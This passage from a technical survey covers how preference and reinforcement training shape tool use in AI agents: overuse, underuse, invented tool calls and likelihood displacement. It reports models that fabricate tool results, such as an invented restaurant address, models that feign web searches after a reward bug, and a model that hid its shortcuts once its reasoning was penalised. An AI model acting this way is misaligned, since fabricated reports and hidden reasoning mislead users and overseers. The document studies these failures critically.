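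Discouraging tool calls too strongly causes underuse. *Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (2026) proves for its reward that if the penalty for calls is large enough relative to the accuracy they add, using any tool earns less reward than answering directly. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) halved its target for tool costs from 8 to 4 and lost 3.14 points of accuracy, which it attributes partly to the loss of cross-checking. Raising the target above 8 brought only modest gains. In *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, all the methods quickly learned to make fewer calls, but the largest reductions sometimes coincided with lower accuracy on medium and hard questions.

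### Training on few calls against many

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* measures overuse in 16 models with access to a Python interpreter. The models made about 0.93 calls per question on GSM8K questions they could usually answer unaided, and only slightly more on harder questions. Access to the tool also lowered accuracy on the simple questions by an average of 3 to 14 points, depending on the group of models.

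The calls can't account for all of this loss. On 15 competition problems that GLM-4.6 usually solved unaided, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69% with the interpreter available, yet it made only 0.07 calls per problem. Even if every call had spoiled a correct answer, that would explain at most 7 of the 16 points. The tool descriptions in the prompt may have distracted the model, an effect that *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) also reports for vision models. Some of the loss may also be regression to the mean, because the study selected these problems for their high scores without tools.

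The study then estimated how well each model could answer each question unaided, using 1,024 attempts per question. Qwen3-8B both overused and underused the tool. It averaged 2.2 calls on questions it answered correctly more than 90% of the time unaided, but often made no call on questions it answered correctly less than 20% of the time.

To reduce overuse, the researchers paired attempts at GSM8K's training questions, preferring correct ones with at most one call to ones with many, and trained for one pass with β = 0.05. The table gives accuracy, with the number of calls per question in brackets:

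| Model | GSM8K | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.1 (2.2) | 43.3 (1.9) | 26.7 (1.2) |
| Qwen3-8B after DPO | 89.6 (1.6) | 33.3 (1.4) | 33.3 (1.5) |
| ReTool-32B | 87.3 (2.5) | 50.0 (3.1) | 36.7 (3.1) |
| ReTool-32B after DPO | 94.2 (0.5) | 53.3 (1.2) | 43.3 (2.5) |

In a separate analysis across all three benchmarks, tool calls fell by 22.7% for Qwen3-8B and by 82.8% for ReTool-32B. The GSM8K results are good evidence that a model can make fewer calls without losing accuracy on easy questions. They don't show that fewer calls caused the higher accuracy, since the study didn't train a model on pairs that differ only in correctness.

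The results on hard questions are less clear. Qwen3-8B lost the equivalent of three problems on AIME24 and gained two on AIME25, and each test has only 30 problems. The training pairs came from school mathematics, where preferring fewer calls is safest. The same pairing rule might do more harm on questions where an extra call often changes the answer.

### Prompts and signals of need inside the model

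A developer might tell the model to call tools less often before trying to change its training. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, using When2Tool, a benchmark of 18 simulated environments. Its tasks test calculation, factual knowledge and the ability to follow a long procedure, such as tracing a program. Each environment has easy, medium and hard tasks. One easy task asks for the capital of France, while a hard one asks about an invented entity, which the model has to look up.

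Sun and colleagues gave six models five kinds of instruction, from requiring tool use to forbidding it. With neutral instructions, the models made 2,100 to 4,400 calls on 2,250 single-step tasks. Telling them that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly had these average effects:

| Task difficulty | Change in calls per task | Change in accuracy (points) | Points lost per call saved |
|---|---|---|---|
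| Easy | −0.55 | −6.3 | 11.3 |
| Medium | −0.47 | −7.9 | 16.9 |
| Hard | −0.35 | −11.1 | 31.5 |

The instruction led the models to skip useful calls as well as needless ones, and accuracy fell almost three times as much for each call skipped on a hard task as for each one skipped on an easy task. Asking the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool didn't solve the problem. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it often wrote that it would call a tool but didn't produce a valid call.

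The models' internal activity was more informative. Sun and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the models' hidden states (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) from just before the answer began. The classifier predicted whether the model would fail without a tool, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen task that needs a tool above a randomly chosen task that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

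They then used the classifier to choose whether the model's response began with a statement that it could solve the task directly or one that it needed a tool. This reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points. On hard tasks, accuracy fell by only 3.4 points per saved call.

The title's claim that models "already know" when to call tools is somewhat too strong. A long multiplication looks hard, so the classifier may partly detect visible signs of difficulty. Cheng and colleagues found a weaker signal on TruthfulQA, where the wording of a question gives little clue to whether the model can answer it. A classifier's success also shows only that the information is present, not that it affects whether the model calls a tool.

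Cheng and colleagues find that in most cases where the model makes a mistaken decision, their classifier correctly predicts whether a tool is needed. Forcing Qwen3-8B to follow the classifier reduced its mistaken decisions from 41.6% to 9.4% on arithmetic and from 30.5% to 19.9% on TruthfulQA. Sun and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning on up to 6,000 examples, but it did not consistently reduce tool calls. Preference training could in principle teach a model to act on the information the classifier uses, but neither study tests this.

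### Calls made only to confirm

Some calls repeat work the model has already finished. *Beyond Accuracy* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as one of four patterns of inefficient tool use. The others are switching between kinds of tools, writing code that fails or returns nothing, and breaking the required format for calls.

They measure cost in prefill token equivalents (PTE), where one unit is the cost of reading one token of context:

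$$\text{PTE} = \sum_i \big(D_{\text{prefill},i} + \gamma\, L_i\, D_{\text{decode},i}\big)$$

For each turn *i*, *D*_prefill is the number of tokens the model reads, *L* is the length of the context and *D*_decode is the number of tokens it writes. The number γ depends on the model and the hardware. The formula assumes that the server discards its stored computations while the tool runs, so the model must reread the whole context after each call. With γ = 0.00163, writing 500 tokens after a context of 5,000 comes to about 9,100 units, more than half of them for rereading. A late call can therefore add many units even if the call itself is short.

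Qwen3-235B-Instruct wrote an answer before calling Python in 81% of its trajectories on MATH500. These trajectories cost 1.77 times as much as the others. The researchers chose a setting where the pattern was especially distinct, so 81% is not a typical rate, and their prompts may also have encouraged it. The sample prompt they published, which is for a different benchmark, includes an instruction to verify every calculation with Python before answering. If the MATH500 prompt included the same instruction, the model was following it in many of these calls.

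A call to confirm an answer also isn't necessarily wasteful. If 10% of a model's answers are wrong and checking corrects half of them, accuracy rises by 5 points, which exactly offsets a penalty of 0.05 per call. Su and colleagues report how often the model made these checks and their cost, but not how often they caught an error.

They also find that wrong trajectories tend to use more tool calls than correct ones, even among problems of similar difficulty. A struggling model may make more calls, so this doesn't show that extra calls cause errors. After controlling for difficulty, the correlation between the number of calls and accuracy is only −0.04, too weak to be useful for labelling pairs.

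### Why underuse persists

Suppose a fraction *u* of a model's attempts call a tool. Attempts with a call succeed with probability *a*, and attempts without one succeed with probability *b*. The probability that two independent attempts form a pair in which a successful call beats a wrong direct answer is

$$2u(1-u)\,a(1-b)$$

With three attempts per question, as in WebThinker, and with *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.3, 1,000 questions yield about 735 such pairs if half the attempts call the tool. The yield falls to about 140 if one attempt in twenty calls it, and to about 29 if one in a hundred does.

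When a model seldom calls a tool, pairs that favour calling become rarer, but so do pairs that favour direct answers, and at the same rate. This scarcity alone only slows learning. The model can get stuck, however, because without practice it may write poor calls. Suppose attempts with a call succeed 35% of the time and direct answers 30%. The call then wins 0.35 × 0.7, or about 25%, of comparisons with a direct answer. The direct answer wins 30%, because the fewer-calls rule prefers it whenever it is correct. Training therefore discourages the tool, even though it already raises accuracy from 30% to 35% and would help more with practice. WebThinker's filter reduces this risk by removing questions that the model has just answered without tools.

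Reinforcement learning can also leave tools underused. In *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*, Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026) trained models that could search the web, run code and zoom in on images. With ordinary GRPO, throughout training, only about 20–35% of attempts used a tool. On about 40% of the questions where the model tried a tool, every attempt that used one failed. For attempts without tools, the figure was about 25%.

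This comparison makes tools look worse than they are, because every attempt in a smaller group is more likely to fail by chance. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, two attempts would both fail 25% of the time, but six would all fail less than 2% of the time. Such failures still affect training. If two of eight attempts use a tool and fail, while three of the other six succeed, GRPO gives the failed tool attempts an advantage of −0.77, which makes calling the tool less likely.

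Low tool use isn't always a fault. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), a vision model trained with GRPO almost stopped using its tool while its accuracy rose. By contrast, *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* reports that training Qwen2.5-7B with a reward for correctness alone increased its calls from 2.2 to 6.8 per question. A theorem in *PRIOR* (2026) helps reconcile these results. Under idealised training on correctness alone, a model's tendency to start a call depends on whether its attempts with tools are more accurate than those without. Its accuracy with tools reflects how well it currently uses them, which may be much worse than it could learn to.

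### Resampling from the tool call

Kang and colleagues' remedy, AXPO, gives the model more practice at the point where it writes a call:

1. It finds questions where every attempt that used a tool failed.
2. It keeps the reasoning from a failed attempt up to the marker that opens the tool call, starting with the attempts whose calls the model found least probable.
3. The model writes several new calls from that point and continues each attempt to the end.

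Every new attempt therefore uses a tool. Suppose the model normally calls a tool in 30% of attempts and succeeds in 20% of those. Eight ordinary attempts have a 39% chance of including a successful call. Eight continuations from a point with the same 20% success rate have an 83% chance. Points taken from failed attempts may well be worse than average, but even with a 10% success rate, the chance is 57%.

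On an 8-billion-parameter model, AXPO raised the average score over nine benchmarks from 60.5 with GRPO to 62.3. The share of attempts with a tool call rose by 28 points during training. On a subset of four benchmarks, these were the average scores:

| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.9 |
| GRPO with a penalty for tool calls | 46.0 |
| GRPO with a bonus for tool calls | 50.8 |
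| GRPO with twice as many attempts | 52.4 |
| AXPO, with up to 25% more attempts | 53.9 |

A bonus for calling tools didn't help, which suggests that the model needed successful examples more than an added incentive. The penalty hurt the most, as one would expect if the model was already using its tools too little.

The same resampling could supply preference pairs for DPO by matching a successful continuation with the failed original. But both would contain the marker that opens the call, so the pair would teach the model how to write the call, not whether to make one. AXPO trains that decision by separately rewarding the reasoning before the call if any continuation succeeds. To train it with DPO, the two responses would have to diverge before the marker, as in the earlier comparison of using and skipping skills.

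## Invented tools and right answers reached by bad tool use

Besides overusing or underusing the tools they have, models can call tools they weren't given or report results that no tool returned. Both are forms of tool hallucination. In one example from Yin and colleagues, a user asks Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to find a restaurant's address with a named tool that isn't available. The model claims to have used the tool and gives the address as 123 Delicious St, Foodville.

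Tool hallucination, such as calling a calculator that doesn't exist, is a mistake on any question, whereas overusing a real calculator wastes time but returns true results. A program can catch a call to a nonexistent tool by comparing the name in the call with the list of available tools. A made-up result is harder to catch because it may appear in an ordinary sentence without any call.

Some definitions are wider, so published rates often aren't comparable. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) also counts calls to real but irrelevant tools and calls with made-up argument values. *StateMirror* (2026) counts any call a coding agent makes based on a false assumption about its environment, and finds at least one such call in 43.9% of 4,398 trajectories.

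### NVIDIA's experiment with DPO

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a technical report on an open model of the same name, uses a much narrower definition. It counts any tool call the model writes when the system message (the developer's opening instructions) declares no tools.

After supervised fine-tuning, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems and 1,000 multiple-choice science questions. NVIDIA then labelled the solutions under three conditions:

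| Condition | Tools declared | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | No | Whether the answer is correct |
| With tools | Yes | Whether the answer is correct |
| Hallucination penalty | No | Any tool call makes the solution dispreferred |

This produced about 50,000 pairs. Training ran for only 50 steps with a batch size of 128, so it used at most 6,400 of them if each item in a batch was one pair. That probably explains why 10,000 pairs worked about as well. The loss also included a small SFT term and a KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point. These were the results, as percentages:

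| Test, without tools | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Invented calls before | Invented calls after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 | 80.88 | 84.58 | 1.25 | 0 |
| GPQA | 65.15 | 69.19 | 8.33 | 0.7 |

The drop in invented calls on GPQA is too large to be chance, but the accuracy gain is less certain. The scores are consistent with a test set of 198 questions, in which case the gain would be only eight more correct answers.

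Fewer invented calls could explain the whole gain on GPQA. If every solution with an invented call failed, then the others were right 71% of the time. Removing the invented calls would alone have raised accuracy to about 70.6%. By the same calculation, fewer invented calls explain only about 1 of the 3.7 points gained on AIME25. The rest must come from the pairs that favoured correct answers, or from chance.

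NVIDIA reports no tests with tools after DPO, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model still called tools when it had them. The pairs with declared tools may have protected this ability.

NVIDIA did not use DPO for the released model because reinforcement learning had already done comparably well, although it gives no hallucination rate for that comparison. *ToolRLA* (2026) reports a similar drop with GRPO, from about 8% after supervised fine-tuning to under 1%. But its system also lists the valid tools at every step and returns an error message naming them after an invalid call, so reinforcement learning may account for only part of the drop.

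A developer can also block invented calls without training. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) checks each call against the registry of tools and their permitted arguments. This would stop a call to an invented tool, but it would not catch the address in Foodville, which the model wrote directly into its answer.

### Does training a model to reason make this worse?

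Yin and colleagues built a benchmark from 296 tools, with two tasks for each. In one task, the model has no tools and the user asks for something that only the missing tool could provide. In the other, the model has one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both tasks, the model should say it lacks the right tool. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, judges the responses.

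They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on synthetic tool tasks, with and without written reasoning before the calls. They then tried two remedies on the reasoning version, an instruction not to use tools that the prompt doesn't provide, and DPO:

| Version | Hallucination, no tools (%) | Hallucination, irrelevant tool (%) | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
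| GRPO without reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| GRPO with reasoning | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |
| GRPO with reasoning, then instruction | 87.5 | 98.9 | 0.44 |
| GRPO with reasoning, then DPO | 55.8 | 71.4 | 0.34 |

Training on GSM8K, which involves no tools, also increased hallucination. Yin and colleagues compared eight other pairs of models or settings, each with one version that had enhanced reasoning and one that didn't. In every pair, the reasoning version hallucinated more on both tasks. Some of the differences are tiny, such as Qwen3-8B's increase from 4.1% to 5.4% without tools, which is four responses. But the consistent direction is good evidence of a link between enhanced reasoning and hallucination.

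The evidence that reasoning itself causes the increase is weaker. The version trained without reasoning hallucinated less, but it also learned much less. Its reward rose by 0.06, compared with 0.23 for the version trained with reasoning. A better test would compare it with an earlier checkpoint of the reasoning version that had reached the same reward.

Yin and colleagues trained with DPO on two kinds of pairs. When the necessary tool was missing, the preferred response stated that it was missing, and the dispreferred one invented the tool and its output. When the tool was available, the preferred response called it correctly, and the dispreferred one refused to help. This training reversed just over 60% of the increase in hallucination, but also nearly half of the increase in reward.

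One model and one DPO result are too little evidence for Yin and colleagues' conclusion that reducing hallucination unavoidably makes the model less useful. A different β, or a larger share of pairs with an available tool, might have reduced usefulness less.

### Why the two experiments differ

NVIDIA nearly eliminated invented calls while accuracy rose, whereas Yin and colleagues only partly reduced them, and performance fell substantially. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments measured different kinds of performance. A model that called tools less readily after training would lose reward on tool tasks but would not score lower on tests without tools.

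The two sets of tasks also gave models different alternatives to inventing a tool call. A model can solve a mathematics problem by reasoning, so it can answer honestly and still be correct. If only a missing tool could supply the answer, the model has to learn to decline, and it may then also decline tasks it could have done. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) studies agents that make up values after a real tool returns nothing usable. It finds that a warning in the prompt works if it names something the model can do instead of answering.

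Self-generated pairs also depend on how often the model hallucinates before preference training. Nemotron invented calls in only 8.33% of its GPQA answers, so it could easily supply preferred examples. The reasoning model that Yin and colleagues trained hallucinated on all 296 questions with an irrelevant tool. Its own attempts would have included few, if any, responses without a hallucination, so a developer would probably have to write preferred examples or get them from another model.

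The measurements differ too. NVIDIA counted only tool calls, so an invented fact without a call wouldn't count. Yin and colleagues used a judge instructed to count any direct answer as a hallucination, so the 55.8% that remained after DPO may include many responses without an invented call.

### Right answers from faulty calls

Even if every call goes to a real tool, a model can reach the right answer by accident. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that had to count the characters in two files and set a ticket's priority based on the counts. It ran the count on the folder name instead, so it never learned either file's count. It then set the priority to 2, which was correct because neither file had more than 20 characters.

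A ranking based only on the final result can't distinguish this attempt from one that counted both files. If the careful attempt used a separate call for each file, WebThinker's rule would rank the faulty attempt higher because it made fewer calls. Success also isn't good evidence that all the calls were sound. *StateMirror* finds calls based on false assumptions in 32.3% of successful coding trajectories, compared with 46.6% of failed ones, though agents may have corrected many of these mistakes later.

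Over many pairs, ranking by the answer still discourages guessing. Suppose a model properly works out a question with four options in 30% of its attempts and guesses at random in the rest. It will be right 47.5% of the time, and 37% of its correct attempts will be guesses. But all of its wrong attempts will be guesses, so guesses will appear more often as the rejected attempt in a pair than as the preferred one.

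The bigger problem is that a shortcut can reach the right answer more often than a sound method. If trying many cases by computer finds the right answer 60% of the time and attempting a proof finds it 40% of the time, the computer search ranks higher, even if the user needs to know why the answer is true.

### Computation in place of reasoning

In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) use the term "tool-induced myopia" for a model narrowing its reasoning to what the tool can compute. They collected 1,679 competition problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient and tested seven models on 1,000 of them.

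Access to Python raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%. Solutions with correct answers omitted 48.8% of the reference solution's steps when models had Python, and 46.2% when they did not. GPT-5, as judge, preferred the solutions without Python in 52.4% of comparisons. These average differences are small, and for two of the seven models GPT-5 preferred the solutions with Python. The researchers also read 70 solutions that looked especially suspicious on their metrics and found myopia in 54.3% of them.

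They then trained GPT-4.1 with DPO, using pairs of solutions that the model wrote itself. It wrote the preferred solution under an instruction to treat code and its results only as hints. It then produced the dispreferred one by rewriting a passage of the preferred solution to rely on the code's output and skip some of the reasoning. The code, its output and the final answer stayed the same, so correctness can't explain the preference.

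| GPT-4.1 with Python | Correct answers (%) | Reference steps missing (%) | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.0 | 49.9 | 85.9 |
| With the instruction, no training | 25.1 | 49.4 | 82.9 |
| After DPO | 27.6 | 46.6 | 83.3 |

GPT-5 preferred the trained model's solutions to the original's in 58.2% of comparisons, but the trained model answered only six more problems correctly. Its step score, which comes from a separate model that grades each step, fell. By this measure DPO made individual steps less correct, whereas Fatahi Bayat and colleagues say it did not fully restore their correctness.

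Pairing responses that are equally correct is a clear improvement over most self-generated pairs, but other confounders remain. The rewriting instructions called for omitting derivations and suggested phrases such as "the computation suggests". The model could therefore lower its loss by writing more or avoiding those phrases, without learning to reason better.

### Calls and citations for show

Some models call a tool without using what it returns. In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied two vision models that crop an image to find a small object and answer a question about it. They looked only at correct answers and used GPT-4o to check whether any crop contained the object. One did in 57% of the correct answers from DeepEyes and 43% of those from Pixel-Reasoner. In the other cases, the models cropped the wrong area and perhaps inferred the answer from the available options.

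Hou and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct answers and adding a bonus for tool calls teaches models to make empty calls. Preference pairs based only on correctness should encourage empty calls less, because calls that don't affect the answer will be about as common in winning attempts as in losing ones.

A similar problem appeared in a commercial model, GPT-5.1. According to an OpenAI account that Jayjader@jlai.lu quotes on a web forum, a training bug rewarded the model for superficial use of its web tool, and it learned to use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports this behavior in 35.2 of every 100,000 turns by a later model, GPT-5.4. The paper's simulation before release had predicted only 1.7, and the estimate was too low mainly because the simulated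 environment differed from the real one. Developers who look for empty calls in simulated environments could underestimate them in the same way.

Models can also cite evidence that doesn't support their answers. In *DiffuseAgent-MI* (2026), 27% of the baseline models' numerically correct answers about scientific figures cited the wrong part of the figure. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) finds that commercial research agents often provide working links to relevant pages that don't support the agents' factual claims.

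Some bad citations occur because the agent sees too little of each source, not because the reward is badly chosen. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), the cited sources supported 45% of a small agent's cited claims. Showing the agent more of each source raised this to 58%.

A program can catch the most obvious cases. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) describes a study by Roh and Han in which agents often answered without reading the passages they had retrieved. A rule that rejected such answers raised accuracy. For preference training, a developer could use a similar rule to avoid marking as preferred any attempt that cites a page the model never opened.

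### What a judge adds and gets wrong

Checking whether a page supports a claim requires reading both, so a developer may need an automated judge. Hou and colleagues give their judge only the question and the tool output, because judging the model's code and reasoning proved unreliable and expensive. Persuasive reasoning therefore can't influence the score, but the judge also can't detect whether the model used the evidence.

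A judge that checks whether the answer agrees with the tool output can make the opposite mistake and reward a model for repeating a tool's error. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models deliberately corrupted tool outputs. With web search, the models adopted the false result 68.0% of the time on average, and some stated the correct answer in their reasoning.

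How a developer combines the judge's score with correctness also matters. *FaithEyes* (2026) tests a reward that gives credit for good tool use only when the final answer is correct. The average number of tool calls fell almost to zero, because good calls on questions the model couldn't answer received no credit. WebThinker never pairs two wrong attempts, so it also gives no credit for a well-chosen search in a failed attempt.

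Judges can also give good work low scores. In the study of tool-induced myopia, the model that scored individual steps gave GPT-4.1-mini 93.0 and GPT-5 only 57.5 when neither had tools, even though GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems. It may penalize long, complicated reasoning even when the reasoning is sound. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) finds that many of the tool calls a judge rates as informative occur on questions the model could already answer without tools.

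Even a fairly accurate judge can produce bad labels when the fault is rare. Suppose 8% of attempts contain a faulty call, and the judge correctly classifies 90% of faulty attempts and 90% of sound ones. It will flag 16.4% of all attempts as faulty, and more than half of those will be sound. Using a program to check for invented tools and unopened sources avoids these errors.

### Shorter reasoning and oversight

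Preferring shorter attempts could also make a model's reasoning less informative to people who read it for signs of bad tool use. WebThinker's last tie-breaker favours shorter attempts, and NVIDIA rewarded shorter reasoning in one stage of Nemotron's training, which made responses about 30% less verbose without reducing accuracy. But accuracy doesn't show whether the shorter reasoning still reveals a guess or an ignored source. The closest evidence, from Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), is only an analogy. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. That penalty depended on the reasoning's content, so a preference for brevity, which depends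 only on length, could have a much weaker effect. WebThinker's rule also applies only when one attempt is considerably longer, so a single sentence admitting a guess would rarely matter, though a long passage of doubts and checks might. A developer could test for the effect by comparing how often a reader spots known tool errors in the model's reasoning before and after training.

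## How the optimisation itself can fail

DPO can damage a model even when every label is correct. Its loss depends only on the gap between the two trajectories' log-ratios, so training can reduce the loss while making the preferred trajectory less likely, as long as the dispreferred one's probability falls by a larger factor.

Suppose β = 0.1 and training has taken the preferred trajectory to a log-ratio of −4 and the dispreferred one to −20. The scaled margin is 0.1 × (−4 − (−20)) = 1.6, and the loss is about 0.18. The preferred trajectory has become 55 times less likely, yet the loss is much lower than the 0.47 in the first worked example, where the preferred trajectory had become seven times as likely.

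During DPO training, the average log-probability of the preferred responses can fall even as the loss falls, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls likelihood displacement. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that this happens on test data as well as on the training pairs.

### Where the probability goes

Probabilities sum to one, so if the preferred and rejected responses lose probability overall, other responses must gain it. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three possible responses, A, B and C, which start at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The only training pair prefers B to A. If A falls to 0.2 and B to 0.25, the model ranks the pair correctly, but C has risen to 0.55 without ever appearing in the data.

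Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. For long trajectories, much of it is probably benign, because a model can word the same search and reasoning in many ways. *AIPO* (2024) describes a benign case in iterative training on chat data, where the log-probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses fell but performance improved. But the probability could also shift to attempts that guess the answer or invent a tool.

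In their simplest experiment, Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt with one-word responses. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No", averaged over ten runs, fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01. "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

Their theory explains how this happens. The model turns its context into a hidden state, and each token has a fixed-length vector of its own. The product of the two gives the token's logit. For a pair of one-token responses, DPO moves the hidden state in the direction *W_w* − *W_l*, the difference between the two tokens' vectors. The logit of any token *z* therefore changes in proportion to

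$$W_z \cdot (W_w - W_l)$$

Anything the two tokens have in common cancels from the difference. Suppose the first number in each vector represents negative meaning and the second represents brevity. The difference between "No" and "Never" is then (−1, 1), which favours words that are less negative and shorter:

| Token | Vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
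| No (preferred) | (2, 1) | −1 | 85% | 13% |
| Never (dispreferred) | (3, 0) | −3 | 5% | 0.1% |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +3 | 10% | 86% |

"No" has become more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" is now more likely than either. (Real training also changes the token vectors, which this example ignores.) Similarly, for tool arguments, training on a pair that prefers "celsius" to "fahrenheit" after an identical prefix might make some third value more likely.

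For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let *H_w* be the sum of the model's hidden states over the preferred response and *H_l* the same sum over the dispreferred one. Then

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

Three models were trained on sets of 512 chat pairs with different scores. The preferred responses' log-probability fell more at higher scores and rose at the lowest ones. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict displacement. So two trajectories may be at risk of displacement even if they share few exact words.

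High-scoring pairs often had a longer dispreferred response, because each extra token adds a hidden state and the hidden states mostly point in similar directions. This is a concern for WebThinker and Tool-Light, since many of their rules mark the attempt with fewer tool calls or less text as preferred.

Researchers don't agree on a single cause of displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several papers that attribute it to similarity between the paired responses, but they measure similarity differently. Im and colleagues instead emphasise that nothing in the loss preserves the pair's total probability. They also find that a few tokens account for much of the fall in probability. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most tokens had log-ratios between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in each response was typically around −10. One token with a log-ratio of −10 makes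 the whole response about 22,000 times less likely, even if the model would still write most of the rest. This helps explain why DPO often improves a model's output despite displacement.

### When training has the opposite effect

Razin and colleagues' most worrying result comes from self-generated pairs. They trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and if only one was a refusal, they labelled the refusal as preferred. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model ranked them. Because the models already refused most requests, more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals.

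After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on test requests. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, also lowered refusal rates. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores made refusals more common than before training.

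WebThinker's tie-breaking rules create a similar situation by pairing two correct attempts. If displacement works the same way there, training a model to prefer two searches to five could make wrong answers more likely. The effect may be weaker, since two research trajectories usually differ more than two short refusals, and Razin and colleagues didn't test tool use. A developer could check by training one model on pairs decided by correctness and another on pairs decided by efficiency, then comparing their accuracy.

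### Adding a likelihood term

The most common remedy adds an SFT term that directly rewards a higher probability for the preferred response:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\, \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

Here |*y_w*| is the length of the preferred response and α sets the weight of the new term. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, tested it with α = 1 on Llama-2-70B-Chat, using pairs of correct and incorrect solutions that the model had written without tools. These are the accuracies after one round:

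| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge (science) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on preferred solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

On GSM8K, the log-probability of the preferred solutions fell under plain DPO and rose with the added term. On MATH, running DPO after SFT undid all the benefit of SFT.

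Xiong and colleagues got mixed results from the term in mathematics with a Python interpreter. Adding it to M-DPO lowered their well-trained model's final scores from 83.9 to 81.7 on GSM8K and from 51.2 to 49.5 on MATH. With a model fine-tuned for only 100 steps, adding it raised the scores after one round from 57.8 to 61.0 on GSM8K and from 27.9 to 30.1 on MATH. They conclude that the term helps when the starting model is undertrained.

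That can't be the whole explanation, because Pang and colleagues' term helped just as much on GSM8K when they fine-tuned the model on the preferred solutions first. But they fine-tuned much more lightly than Xiong and colleagues, who used up to 510,000 demonstrations.

In the third round of Xiong and colleagues' experiment, the preferred trajectories had an average log-probability of about −166 without the term and −126 with it, yet the model trained without the term was more accurate. A low log-probability for preferred trajectories is therefore worth investigating, but it does not prove harm.

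### Other remedies

Xiong and colleagues found that DPO was very sensitive to the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. At 10⁻⁶, the model's reasoning collapsed after a few training steps. At 2 × 10⁻⁷ or 4 × 10⁻⁷, with attempts sampled from the current model, its reasoning improved. They give no scores for the failed runs. Their explanation is that the gradient of log π(*y_l*), which equals the gradient of π(*y_l*) divided by π(*y_l*), can become very large when the dispreferred response *y_l* is already improbable. Training then mostly suppresses that response and barely raises the preferred one. Attempts freshly sampled from the current model start with reasonably high probabilities, which is another argument for online DPO.

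Im and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the pair's total probability near its starting value:

$$\lambda \left(\log \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)^2$$

The bar denotes a response's probability raised to the power 1/length, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty still lets the preferred response gain probability, but mainly from the dispreferred one, and so protects responses outside the pair. In training on chat data, it kept the preferred responses' likelihood roughly steady.

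Developers can leave shared tokens out of the loss. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes masking formatting tokens, including those that end a response, because training on them could make the model repeat itself or stop abruptly. Llama 3's developers also added a likelihood term with a weight of 0.2. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes masking everything except the formatting in pairs with identical reasoning but different formatting, so that training doesn't penalise valid reasoning in the rejected response.

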